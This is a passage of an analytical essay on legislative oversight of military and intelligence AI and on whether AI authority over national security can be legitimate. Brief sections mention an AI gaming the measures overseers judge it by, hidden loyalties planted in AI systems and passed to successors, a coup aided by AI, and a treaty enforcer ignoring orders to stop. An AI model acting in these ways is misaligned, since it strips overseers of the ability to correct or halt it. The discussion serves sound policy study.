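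Congressional committees could demand briefings, documents and testimony once they knew what to ask about. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) explains that legislators may not learn that an AI system helped write an intelligence report or contributed to civilian harm. If the Pentagon described the port incident only as a cyberattack that spread too far, legislators might not ask about the 96%. The House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would create a chief AI officer for the country's 18 intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). That would give the committee an obvious person to question, although the officer would work for the Director of National Intelligence.

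A shipping company could sue for its losses, but it would first have to show that the United States was responsible. American judges rarely hear such cases, and Deeks expects them to defer to the executive when they do. The explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013) describe how British courts handle secret evidence. The judge and the government can see material that the excluded party cannot, as can a "special advocate", a lawyer who represents that party's interests. In the port case, a special advocate could ask for the basis of the prediction, but she would have very little to challenge if the only record was the figure itself.

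An ally that supplied intelligence about the navy could ask how the system had used it, and could refuse to share more. That gives the ally real leverage, but it would see only what American officials chose to show it. Journalists rely on insiders who are troubled by what they have seen. Deeks thinks AI may weaken leaks as a check. One likely reason is that if software replaces a dozen analysts who would have argued about the port, fewer people know about the decision and there is no dissenting memo to leak. Reporters also can't use American freedom of information law to get files from the contractor, because the law doesn't apply to contractors.

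### Deeks's remedies

Deeks wants Congress to pass a single law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on its covert action law. The law would require reports on how agencies use such systems and notice of certain decisions, and would ban AI from nuclear command and control. She proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, an expert oversight board inside the executive branch, and a process in which several agencies review high-risk tools before anyone uses them. She also wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it tests the systems.

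Patel supports most of this but doubts that existing notification laws fit AI. Those laws were designed for separate, identifiable actions such as a raid, while a system that helps to run a battlefield may work continuously. If it made 300 recommendations a day and each required a notice, a committee would receive about 110,000 notices a year. Congress would have to decide which recommendations matter enough to report, such as those that could affect civilian infrastructure. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could understand the information. A permanent expert staff is the best answer to that problem and would probably do more good than another reporting requirement.

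She is not optimistic about public explanations either, because agencies could fill them with boilerplate. An army can truthfully announce that it tests its data and trains its users without revealing that its officers have four minutes per decision. Deeks expects the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates. Patel isn't sure the court would ask, and thinks Congress could require agencies to disclose this information.

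Deeks hopes technology companies can restrain the government, but Patel doubted this in 2025 because AI companies were urging agencies to buy more of their products. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms in 2026 shows that a company may at least try to restrain the government, but the Pentagon then stopped using Anthropic's products.

### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a narrower rule for cyber weapons. It would cover offensive systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one and that could affect civilian infrastructure. A government that authorised such a system would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee that can receive secrets. The notice would confirm that the government had established who deployed the system and who commanded it, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate.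 It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying secret evidence.

The committee could then question the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment, in a closed session, and publish a summary with the secrets removed. Malik and colleagues rely on this testimony to keep the notices truthful. An official can write a false notice in ten minutes, but several reviewers would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this in secret oversight, and that research suggests legislators avoid such laborious checking and prefer to wait for somebody to raise an alarm. With a dated notice, a committee would at least know when to start asking.

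The rule deals fairly well with Patel's worry about systems that never stop, because it requires one notice for each authorisation instead of each action. In the port case, the notice might have listed the naval network but not the port, and the committee would still have had a written prediction to compare with the result.

However, the 72 hours run from authorisation, so an attack that started an hour later could be over before the committee heard of it. The rule also excludes purely defensive tools, so an agency would be tempted to describe a counterattack as defence.

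A more serious drafting problem is that the notice must confirm "command attribution", which Malik and colleagues define using the Rome Statute's test for command responsibility. A commander meets that test only by failing to take reasonable measures against the system's unlawful use. Read literally, the definition would require the government to report its own commander's failure before the duty applied. Malik and colleagues recognise a related weakness, that a government could avoid the duty by never making the finding. They propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself, which would fix both problems if the notice no longer had to confirm command attribution.

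### Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon

Malik and colleagues begin by claiming that no legislature has ever reviewed an autonomous cyber weapon before its use, and they support this with three cases. Nobody outside government could know whether the claim is true, since such a review would be secret.

Stuxnet, a program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, came to light in 2010. Citing a journalist's book, Malik and colleagues write that no congressional committee heard about the operation beforehand. That may be right, but the public record isn't enough to confirm or refute it. In 2008 the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote that congressional leaders had received a secret presidential document on covert operations against Iran, though he didn't mention a cyber weapon. Malik and colleagues also say that Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 confirmed American and Israeli involvement.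 Snowden asserted this in an interview, and most experts believe it, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Malik and colleagues call the deployment human-supervised, but the plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the program had to carry out its sabotage alone, following fixed rules.

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya program in Ukraine in 2017. It spread by itself to dozens of countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers. Notifying Russia's parliament would probably have changed nothing, because that parliament doesn't oversee military intelligence independently.

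Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon broke into the networks of American infrastructure companies. Malik and colleagues describe the hackers' movement through these networks as "AI-driven" and call this the most AI-intensive of their three cases. They cite only an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's 2024 advisory describes people typing commands by hand, using stolen accounts and tools already on the network, and does not support the claim that AI directed them. On this evidence, Volt Typhoon was the least autonomous of the three cases, which undercuts the paper's suggestion that they show growing autonomy.

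None of the three cases, therefore, is a good example of an AI system escaping democratic review. Malik and colleagues say their rule would have created an opportunity for accountability in all three cases, but they accept that China has no committee that could have received the notice. Only Stuxnet involved countries where the rule might have mattered.

### Committees that can see secrets but not operations

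Malik and colleagues compared six national committees, five of which have some access to secret material. They found that the laws granting this access often exclude current operations, because governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators wouldn't second-guess operations in progress. Committees with access may therefore still be unable to receive a 72-hour notice.

| Committee | Obstacle to a 72-hour notice, in the paper's reading |
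|---|---|
| United States, intelligence committees | Can receive notice of covert action, but not of military cyber operations |
| Britain, Intelligence and Security Committee | Cannot consider an ongoing operation |
| Australia, intelligence and security committee | Cannot review any particular operation |
| France, intelligence delegation | Cannot see ongoing operations or the government's instructions for them |
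| Germany, intelligence oversight panel | Covers the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India, defence committee | Has no legal right to secret briefings |

The paper concludes that at most one of the six, the American one, could lawfully receive the notice today. This is too strong for Britain. The explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* list three ways for the committee to consider an operation, and the paper gives only the first, which requires the operation to be over. The prime minister can also ask the committee to consider an operation, or an agency can volunteer the information. So a British government could lawfully send the notice today, but the committee couldn't demand it.

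Malik and colleagues checked their reading by putting the same question separately to three copies of a language model. All three answered that the British committee couldn't receive such material, missing the voluntary route as the researchers had. Their agreement wasn't independent confirmation, because they were copies of the same model.

In Britain, the *Justice and Security Act 2013* also lets the prime minister require the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament to leave out of its public reports anything that would harm the intelligence agencies' work, though each report must state whether it leaves anything out. The committee's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) explains that the public version matches the secret one sent to the prime minister, apart from redactions.

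The paper is right about Australia's intelligence committee. The law stops the committee from reviewing particular operations that "have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken", as quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Functions of the Committee*, so it could not inquire into the port even years later. But the paper doesn't mention the separate defence committee that Australia set up in March 2026. That committee can receive secret information, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Role of the Committee* lists war and warlike operations, "including ongoing conflicts", among the things it may examine.

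It is uncertain how much that helps, because a secret cyberattack in peacetime may not count as warlike. The Parliamentary Library's *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025*, an analysis of the bill as introduced, also notes that the governing party holds a majority on the committee. The committee can't review the spending or administration of Australia's signals intelligence agency, which is the agency most likely to run such an attack, but it can ask the agency's head for a briefing.

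Malik and colleagues model their reform on Canada, where a minister can block review of an ongoing operation if the review would harm it, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would add a duty to give a committee the authorisation record at the start. This is a sensible compromise, since the committee would have the record before anyone knew whether the operation would go wrong.

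### What American law already requires

American law separates covert action from military operations. A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding" and report it to the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees.

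The law is looser than Malik and colleagues suggest when they write that the full committees must then learn of the action within a bounded period. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the law sets no number of days. If only the eight know, the president must within 180 days either tell all committee members or give the eight fresh reasons for not doing so, and can keep renewing those reasons.

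The port attack would probably not count as covert action. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which the covert-action law excludes. Malik and colleagues conclude that Congress would learn of the attack only in the quarterly cyber operations briefing required by section 484 of Title 10. They contrast this with section 130f of the same title, which requires written notice within 48 hours of a raid to kill or capture a named person.

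The paper's central claim about American military law, that no committee receives a report on an individual cyber operation, is wrong. The paper omits section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of each sensitive military cyber operation, offensive or defensive. Section 396 also requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

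Section 395 still leaves gaps. It mainly covers operations against a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting, and only if they carry at least a medium risk of something such as civilian damage, detection or retaliation. If officers relied on the AI system's 96% to estimate that civilian damage would be low, the system's mistake could help exempt the attack from the notice requirement. Once the cranes stopped, the actual damage should make notice mandatory, provided the unit found out about it. The notice also comes after the operation, and it is unclear when an operation ends if the software keeps spreading for months. Neither section requires the Pentagon to tell the committees whether an AI system chose the target. Congress could fix this by amending section 395, without creating a new oversight system.

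### Notice before, notice after, and audit

Notice before use, notice afterwards and periodic audits each need different records. Only notice before use could have kept the port open. A committee can't veto an operation, but its members can object in private or threaten the budget. At that stage they can judge only a prediction, while notice afterwards lets them compare the prediction with the result. A periodic audit comes later still and examines a sample of ordinary decisions, including those that seemed to go well.

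| Record | Notice before use | Notice afterwards | Periodic audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version approved, with its test results | The version that ran | Every version used, and when it changed |
| Inputs | The kinds of data it will receive | The data it had at the time | Saved data for a random sample |
| Options shown | The actions it may propose | The list on the officer's screen, in order | How often officers chose the first option |
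| Human changes | The limits people set | What the officer altered or rejected | How often officers altered or rejected anything |
| Time spent | The time allowed for review | Minutes from display to approval | The spread across officers and shifts |

In the port case, the records kept for notice afterwards would show the 96%, the four minutes and whether the port appeared anywhere in the data, but not why the model gave 96%. A language model can write an explanation on request, but investigators should check it like any other output, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Investigators could learn more by rerunning the saved version of the model on the saved data, then adding the port to the data and running it again to see whether the prediction changed.

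Audits are better at finding habits than single disasters. Suppose officers approve 2% of the system's 110,000 yearly recommendations in under ten seconds. A random sample of 200 recommendations has a 98% chance of including at least one of these quick approvals, but only about a one in 550 chance of including the port attack. A committee therefore needs notice of the few operations that could do serious harm, and audits for everything else. Both depend on somebody deciding, before the system goes into service, to keep the records, because nobody can accurately remember a year later what a screen showed.

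### Speed and secrets

American law already answers most of the usual objection to notifying legislators, which is that it would delay the response to an enemy. *General congressional oversight provisions*, Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, makes clear that informing the intelligence committees doesn't mean asking for their approval. A notice due 48 hours after an operation can't delay it, and software can save the version, the inputs and the time spent while the officer works. Advance notice takes more effort, and an officer with four minutes couldn't give it, but her superiors could when they authorise the system months earlier.

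The worry about exposing methods is more serious. A full log of what the system looks for would help an enemy fool the system, and every extra reader could leak it. Supporters of the bill behind the cyber notices took this worry seriously, according to an earlier Federal News Network report. Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, accepted that the information was highly sensitive, but argued that the committees directly involved in defence should have it. Section 395 requires those committees to protect what they receive.

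Agencies could also keep the full logs in their own buildings and let cleared auditors read them there. So that nobody could rewrite a log unnoticed after a disaster, the agency could send the committee a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the file is created. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if somebody changes the file.

Governments can also tell the public more than they usually say they can. Patel points out that Congress required the executive to review important rulings of the secret surveillance court for release. From the published versions, though partly blacked out, the public has learned how some long-hidden programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. A summary of the port case could likewise leave out the country, the navy and the weakness the attack exploited. It could still report that software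 had estimated a 96% chance that the attack would stay inside a military network, that an officer approved it in four minutes, and that a civilian port then closed for nine days.

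## Whether a population can accept machine authority over its security

A committee with every log of a machine's decision might still be unable to tell voters why the machine made it. Whether voters could have good reason to accept the decision anyway depends on what makes authority legitimate. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, describes two main schools. One judges a way of making decisions by its results, and the other by its procedure, for example whether the people affected can understand it and take part. Danaher combines them, because judging by results alone could justify abusing witnesses to get accurate verdicts, and judging by procedure alone could justify a polite process that leads to disaster. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that good results and fair procedures are not enough unless the people affected have also authorised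 the decision-maker.

Suppose a country has let an AI system handle its military crises for 30 years. The system decides when to mobilise, what to concede and when to fight. It has handled 60 serious crises without a war, while cabinets in similar countries went to war in about one crisis in 20. No citizen, minister or engineer can follow the system's reasons. Last spring it gave up a fishing ground to a neighbour, and 4,000 families lost their livelihood.

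### The case on results

Cabinets with the usual record would have fought about three wars in those 60 crises. If each war killed 20,000 people, the system has saved 60,000 lives. Anyone who prefers a cabinet because its reasons are easier to follow must explain why that is worth 60,000 deaths.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority supports accepting an AI system's authority over security. On this view, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens have good reason to avoid a pointless war. They need to be able to check the system's record, but they don't need to understand how it avoids such a war.

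It is hard to judge the system by its record. Cabinets that go to war in 5% of crises would have only a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 crises without a war, so luck is an unlikely explanation for thirty years of peace. But they would have a 36% chance of getting through the first 20, so people who trusted the system after ten years had little evidence. Rost adds that a powerful decision-maker changes the world its overseers would need for a comparison. For example, they can't find out whether the neighbour would have attacked last spring if the fleet had stayed in place.

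Rost also warns that a system much more capable than its overseers could anticipate and shape the measures they judge it by. A system judged only on avoiding war could get a perfect score by giving in to every neighbour's demands. Parliament could also count lost territory and fisheries, but someone would then have to decide how many fishing grounds are worth going to war over, and the system's record of preventing wars can't settle that question.

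Even a perfect record might not be enough to justify an AI system's authority over a population's security. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command. A doctor who knows what a patient should eat, for example, still isn't entitled to lock the patient's fridge. The analogy is weaker for war, because a patient who eats badly mostly harms himself, while a cabinet that blunders into war kills other people.

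### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" to describe government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part and to understand how officials reach them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy.

He illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is room, so books may sit beside saucepans. Everyone understands that this saves space and time, but nobody could run the warehouse without the software, because workers can't find anything unless it directs them. A foreign ministry could become just as dependent if it arranged its intelligence files and diplomatic cables for an AI system to read, and its own officials could no longer find what they needed.

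Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a system's decisions, not just know roughly what the system is for. Human review may not achieve this, because the reviewers may not understand the system either. If only a few specialists understand it, citizens are ruled by experts instead of by an algorithm. Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI to explain the other systems. But he notes that in human-computer chess teams, top human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. People with AI assistants might likewise learn to defer more without understanding more.

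Danaher thinks people have to weigh the loss he sees against the gains from such systems, which can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle the systems.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant way. Accusing software of breaking its duty to a fishing family is indeed odd, but the ministers who keep the system running have duties, and the family can reasonably demand an explanation from them.

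### Lazar's duty to explain

Lazar's standard is easier to meet. He argues that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. In his example, a town appoints 100 litter wardens at random, in secret, and keeps no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter. She may be a warden, but nobody can check, so the town has failed to give her authority over you.

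Governments therefore owe explanations to the whole political community, including the people a decision hurts. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow these explanations, which doesn't require a technical account of the model. After the loss of the fishing ground, ministers could say which rules the system applied, what evidence it had, whether it had treated similar disputes alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who had authorised it to decide. Engineers could test much of this even without understanding the system's reasoning. Lazar would let the government give the secret parts of an explanation to elected representatives in a secure setting, though secrecy laws often prevent even those representatives from learning about current operations.

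He also wants people to have some access to the reasons themselves. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. A country that gives up fishing grounds on a system's unexplained instructions has a similar problem, although the system, unlike an astrologer, has a record of 60 crises.

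Patients take drugs that work for unknown reasons, so perhaps citizens should accept an AI system's security decisions without knowing the reasons for them. Lazar answers that medicine has randomised trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share. Nobody can run a randomised trial of wars, and a government's interests often differ from its citizens'. Another objection to asking for the system's reasons is that people don't really know their own. Even if a minister doesn't know why she distrusted an ambassador, though, cabinet minutes can show what she had read and who disagreed with her.

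Better research tools might make the system's reasoning visible. Rost separates this problem from a deeper one, in which people can see the reasoning but no human could follow it. Limiting the system to reasons people can follow might then lead to more deaths. Suppose a version with that limit went to war in one crisis in 100. Over 60 crises it would still prevent 2.4 of the three expected wars, and many citizens could reasonably accept the difference in order to understand their own government. If the limit removed nearly all of the benefit, the choice would be much harder. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth.

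### Central bankers, judges and generals

Democracies already give power to experts whose judgments most voters can't check. A central bank can raise mortgage payments across a country without a vote. Voters can accept this because the bank has a limited job, gives reasons, and answers to politicians who can replace its leaders. Courts add a right of appeal. Generals advise on war, but President Truman could still dismiss Douglas MacArthur in 1951 despite knowing far less about fighting.

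| Feature | Human experts | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | A central bank has an inflation target | Easy for intercepting missiles, hard for avoiding war, which affects trade, borders and alliances |
| Reasons | Judges publish their judgments | It can report rules and evidence, but not reasoning that people can follow |
| Appeal | A higher court can reverse a ruling | Possible before giving up a fishing ground, but not during a missile attack |
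| Removal | A president can dismiss a general | Parliament can switch it off if somebody else can still do the job |

Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws similar conditions from the law governing US government agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges who can't assess the agency's science can still check that it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones invented afterwards. The public can comment on new rules before they take effect. Caputo thinks AI could meet some of these conditions better than officials do, if researchers learn to read its reasoning. He also suggests that only people, or AI under close human direction, should decide some matters, possibly including the rules for autonomous military AI.

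In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret risk score when sentencing, with warnings about its limits. Rost explains that the score could inform the sentence but not determine it. That restriction works while a judge can form her own view of the defendant, but it would do little for a cabinet that had no independent view of a crisis.

Rost worries most that the checks on a far more capable AI system would fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still see that inflation is 9% and replace the governor. But judging the AI system's reasons, hearing an appeal and deciding whether to remove it all require someone who can tell a good decision from a bad one.

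An expiry date requires less understanding. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC, once the crisis was over. Parliament could let the system's authority lapse unless it voted to renew it. The Roman limit held partly because dictators feared for their reputations and political futures, which software doesn't have. A modern limit would depend on who controls the computers and whether any diplomats still know how to handle a crisis. The country could give its diplomats a random share of minor disputes, which would keep them in practice and give parliament some of the comparison missing from the system's record.

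### A state that no longer needs its people

Conditions like these work only while the government has a reason to respect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken that reason without a coup or rebellion. People influence a state by voting, and also indirectly because it needs their work. If AI does that work and the state is funded by taxes on AI profits, it has little incentive to represent its citizens. A general strike would cripple a government that gets 60% of its tax revenue from wages, but one that gets only 5% could wait for the strikers to give up. An automated army would remove another source of influence, since the state wouldn't need anyone to enlist.

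Each step in handing decisions to AI could look reasonable. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that didn't, and would then have less money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction, and that nobody has a convincing plan to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

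Pensioners provide a stronger objection. Most no longer work and none will be conscripted, yet politicians protect their pensions because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy despite decades of large oil revenues, which make its government less dependent on taxing wages. But Norway had a strong parliament and strong unions before it found the oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Both examples suggest that rights people win while they have leverage can survive after they lose some of it. They don't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody, because no such state has existed. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to write limits on machine authority early than as a forecast.

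### Soldiers who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a state by force has always required other people, who can refuse. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 13%. If AI forces replace most of the officers and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 90%. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and that these loyalties could spread if the systems help to build their successors.

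This matters for the country in the example even if its system has kept the peace. If a minister secretly altered the system to serve her party, citizens would find its order to move troops into the capital no harder to understand than its order to give up the fishing ground. If they had learned to accept unexplained orders, they would have little reason to object until the troops arrived.

But human refusal is an unreliable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. Armies also carry out many coups, so replacing ambitious colonels with software that obeys only lawful orders could make coups rarer. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against AI systems assisting with coups, and several independent bodies to oversee the systems.

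But somebody has to decide what counts as lawful. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, and the software would have to obey one of them. Thousands of human soldiers facing the same choice would each judge for themselves, while every copy of a program might give the same answer. A program that can refuse a usurper can also wrongly refuse an elected president. Using several systems from different builders, and requiring more than one institution to confirm any order to use force at home, would reduce both risks. These safeguards would also slow the response to a real uprising, but they are probably worth the delay.

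### What people tell pollsters

In March 2026, 75% of American adults agreed that wartime decisions to use lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and that AI shouldn't make them entirely alone, while 11% disagreed and 14% weren't sure. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 people for this *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on AI policy. Rocco cites the result in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, ARI's statement welcoming oversight measures in the Senate's defence bill.

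The first question's wording makes it easy to agree. A captain who approves 900 strikes in a shift would count as "involved", and the only alternative mentioned is leaving everything to AI. In the same poll, 29% agreed when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves to kill. Since 75% had agreed with the first question, at least 4% agreed with both. The second was a yes-or-no question with answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which may have confused some respondents.

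Other American polls had different results because the pollsters asked different questions. In the fifth week of the Iran conflict, Fox News reported that 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 7% would leave it to AI alone. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, reports in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) that 49% of 1,976 adults polled in February supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% were in favour, but Americans became less wary if a foreign rival was building them first. Voters, like governments, seem to want restraint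 mainly when they expect rivals to show it too.

The best international evidence comes from a survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 for academic researchers, as part of a series by bidt, a Bavarian research institute. It covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, respondents gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". But its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. An offensive system might have scored lower.

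People who thought AI would benefit society were much more supportive of its military uses. Those who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared what rivals would do with it. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so two Germans could easily disagree more than the average German and the average American.

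None of these polls described a system with a thirty-year record of peace. A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer by asking Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Even then, 81% wanted both an AI and a person, and 3% wanted AI alone. The 81% may have doubted that AI would be more accurate, or thought two readers better than one. But their answer fits the view that people want more from a decision-maker than good results.

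### Why support is not authorisation

People don't necessarily trust the humans in charge either. AP-NORC (2026) found in a February poll that 59% of Americans had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, while 27% had a great deal or quite a bit. Trump still had authority over those weapons because he had won an election under rules that also limit his term and let Congress remove him. Public trust alone would not give an AI system that authority, even if 80% of people trusted it.

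Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which should be informed, public and possible to withdraw. A poll respondent reacts to one sentence, without knowing which system a government would use or what limits it would have. She can't withdraw her answer if the system later gives up her fishing ground. Measuring her wishes more accurately wouldn't help. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a government that acts on AI-generated summaries of what people want, and objects that citizens would not have given informed consent and would lack equal control and a way to contest the result.

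The country could have given power to its system in two ways. In one, parties fought an election over it, and parliament passed a law setting its limits and votes every five years on whether to renew it. In the other, the defence ministry began by asking the system for advice, and after years in which nobody overruled it, the cabinet stopped meeting about crises. The system's record and reasons are the same in both cases, but only in the first has anyone authorised it. The second seems more likely in practice, because each step looks like a small administrative change. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the phrase "governance by no one" for algorithmic rule without justifications, an identifiable author or any real chance of reconsideration.

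### Foreigners and future citizens

A domestic election cannot authorise the system on behalf of people in other countries. The same is true of any army, but it means that foreigners can judge the system only by its results and procedures. If the system avoided an attack on its own country by diverting it to a third one, where 30,000 people died, its record might still be "no wars", and foreigners would have no reason to accept a record that left out those deaths. One model in Fitoussi's test was much more likely to risk civilians of some nationalities than of others, so inspectors should check how much weight a system gives to foreign lives.

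Lazar thinks an army owes its own people's representatives an explanation of its AI-assisted decisions, but doesn't owe one to its adversaries, who could exploit it. That is reasonable during a battle, but much less convincing for civilians who live near a target, especially once the fighting is over. A government could then tell them what happened and pay compensation without giving an enemy much help.

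Future citizens can't consent either. After thirty years, nobody under 48 would have been old enough to vote when the country first adopted the system. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that laws should expire after 19 years, because he thought one generation had no right to bind the next. Constitutions routinely bind people who weren't alive to approve them, but later generations can usually amend them. They couldn't change a treaty enforcer that ignores orders to stop, like the one in *AI 2027*, however well it kept the peace. Renewal votes would give new voters a say in whether the system stays, but they would have a real choice only if the country still had people who could do the system's job.
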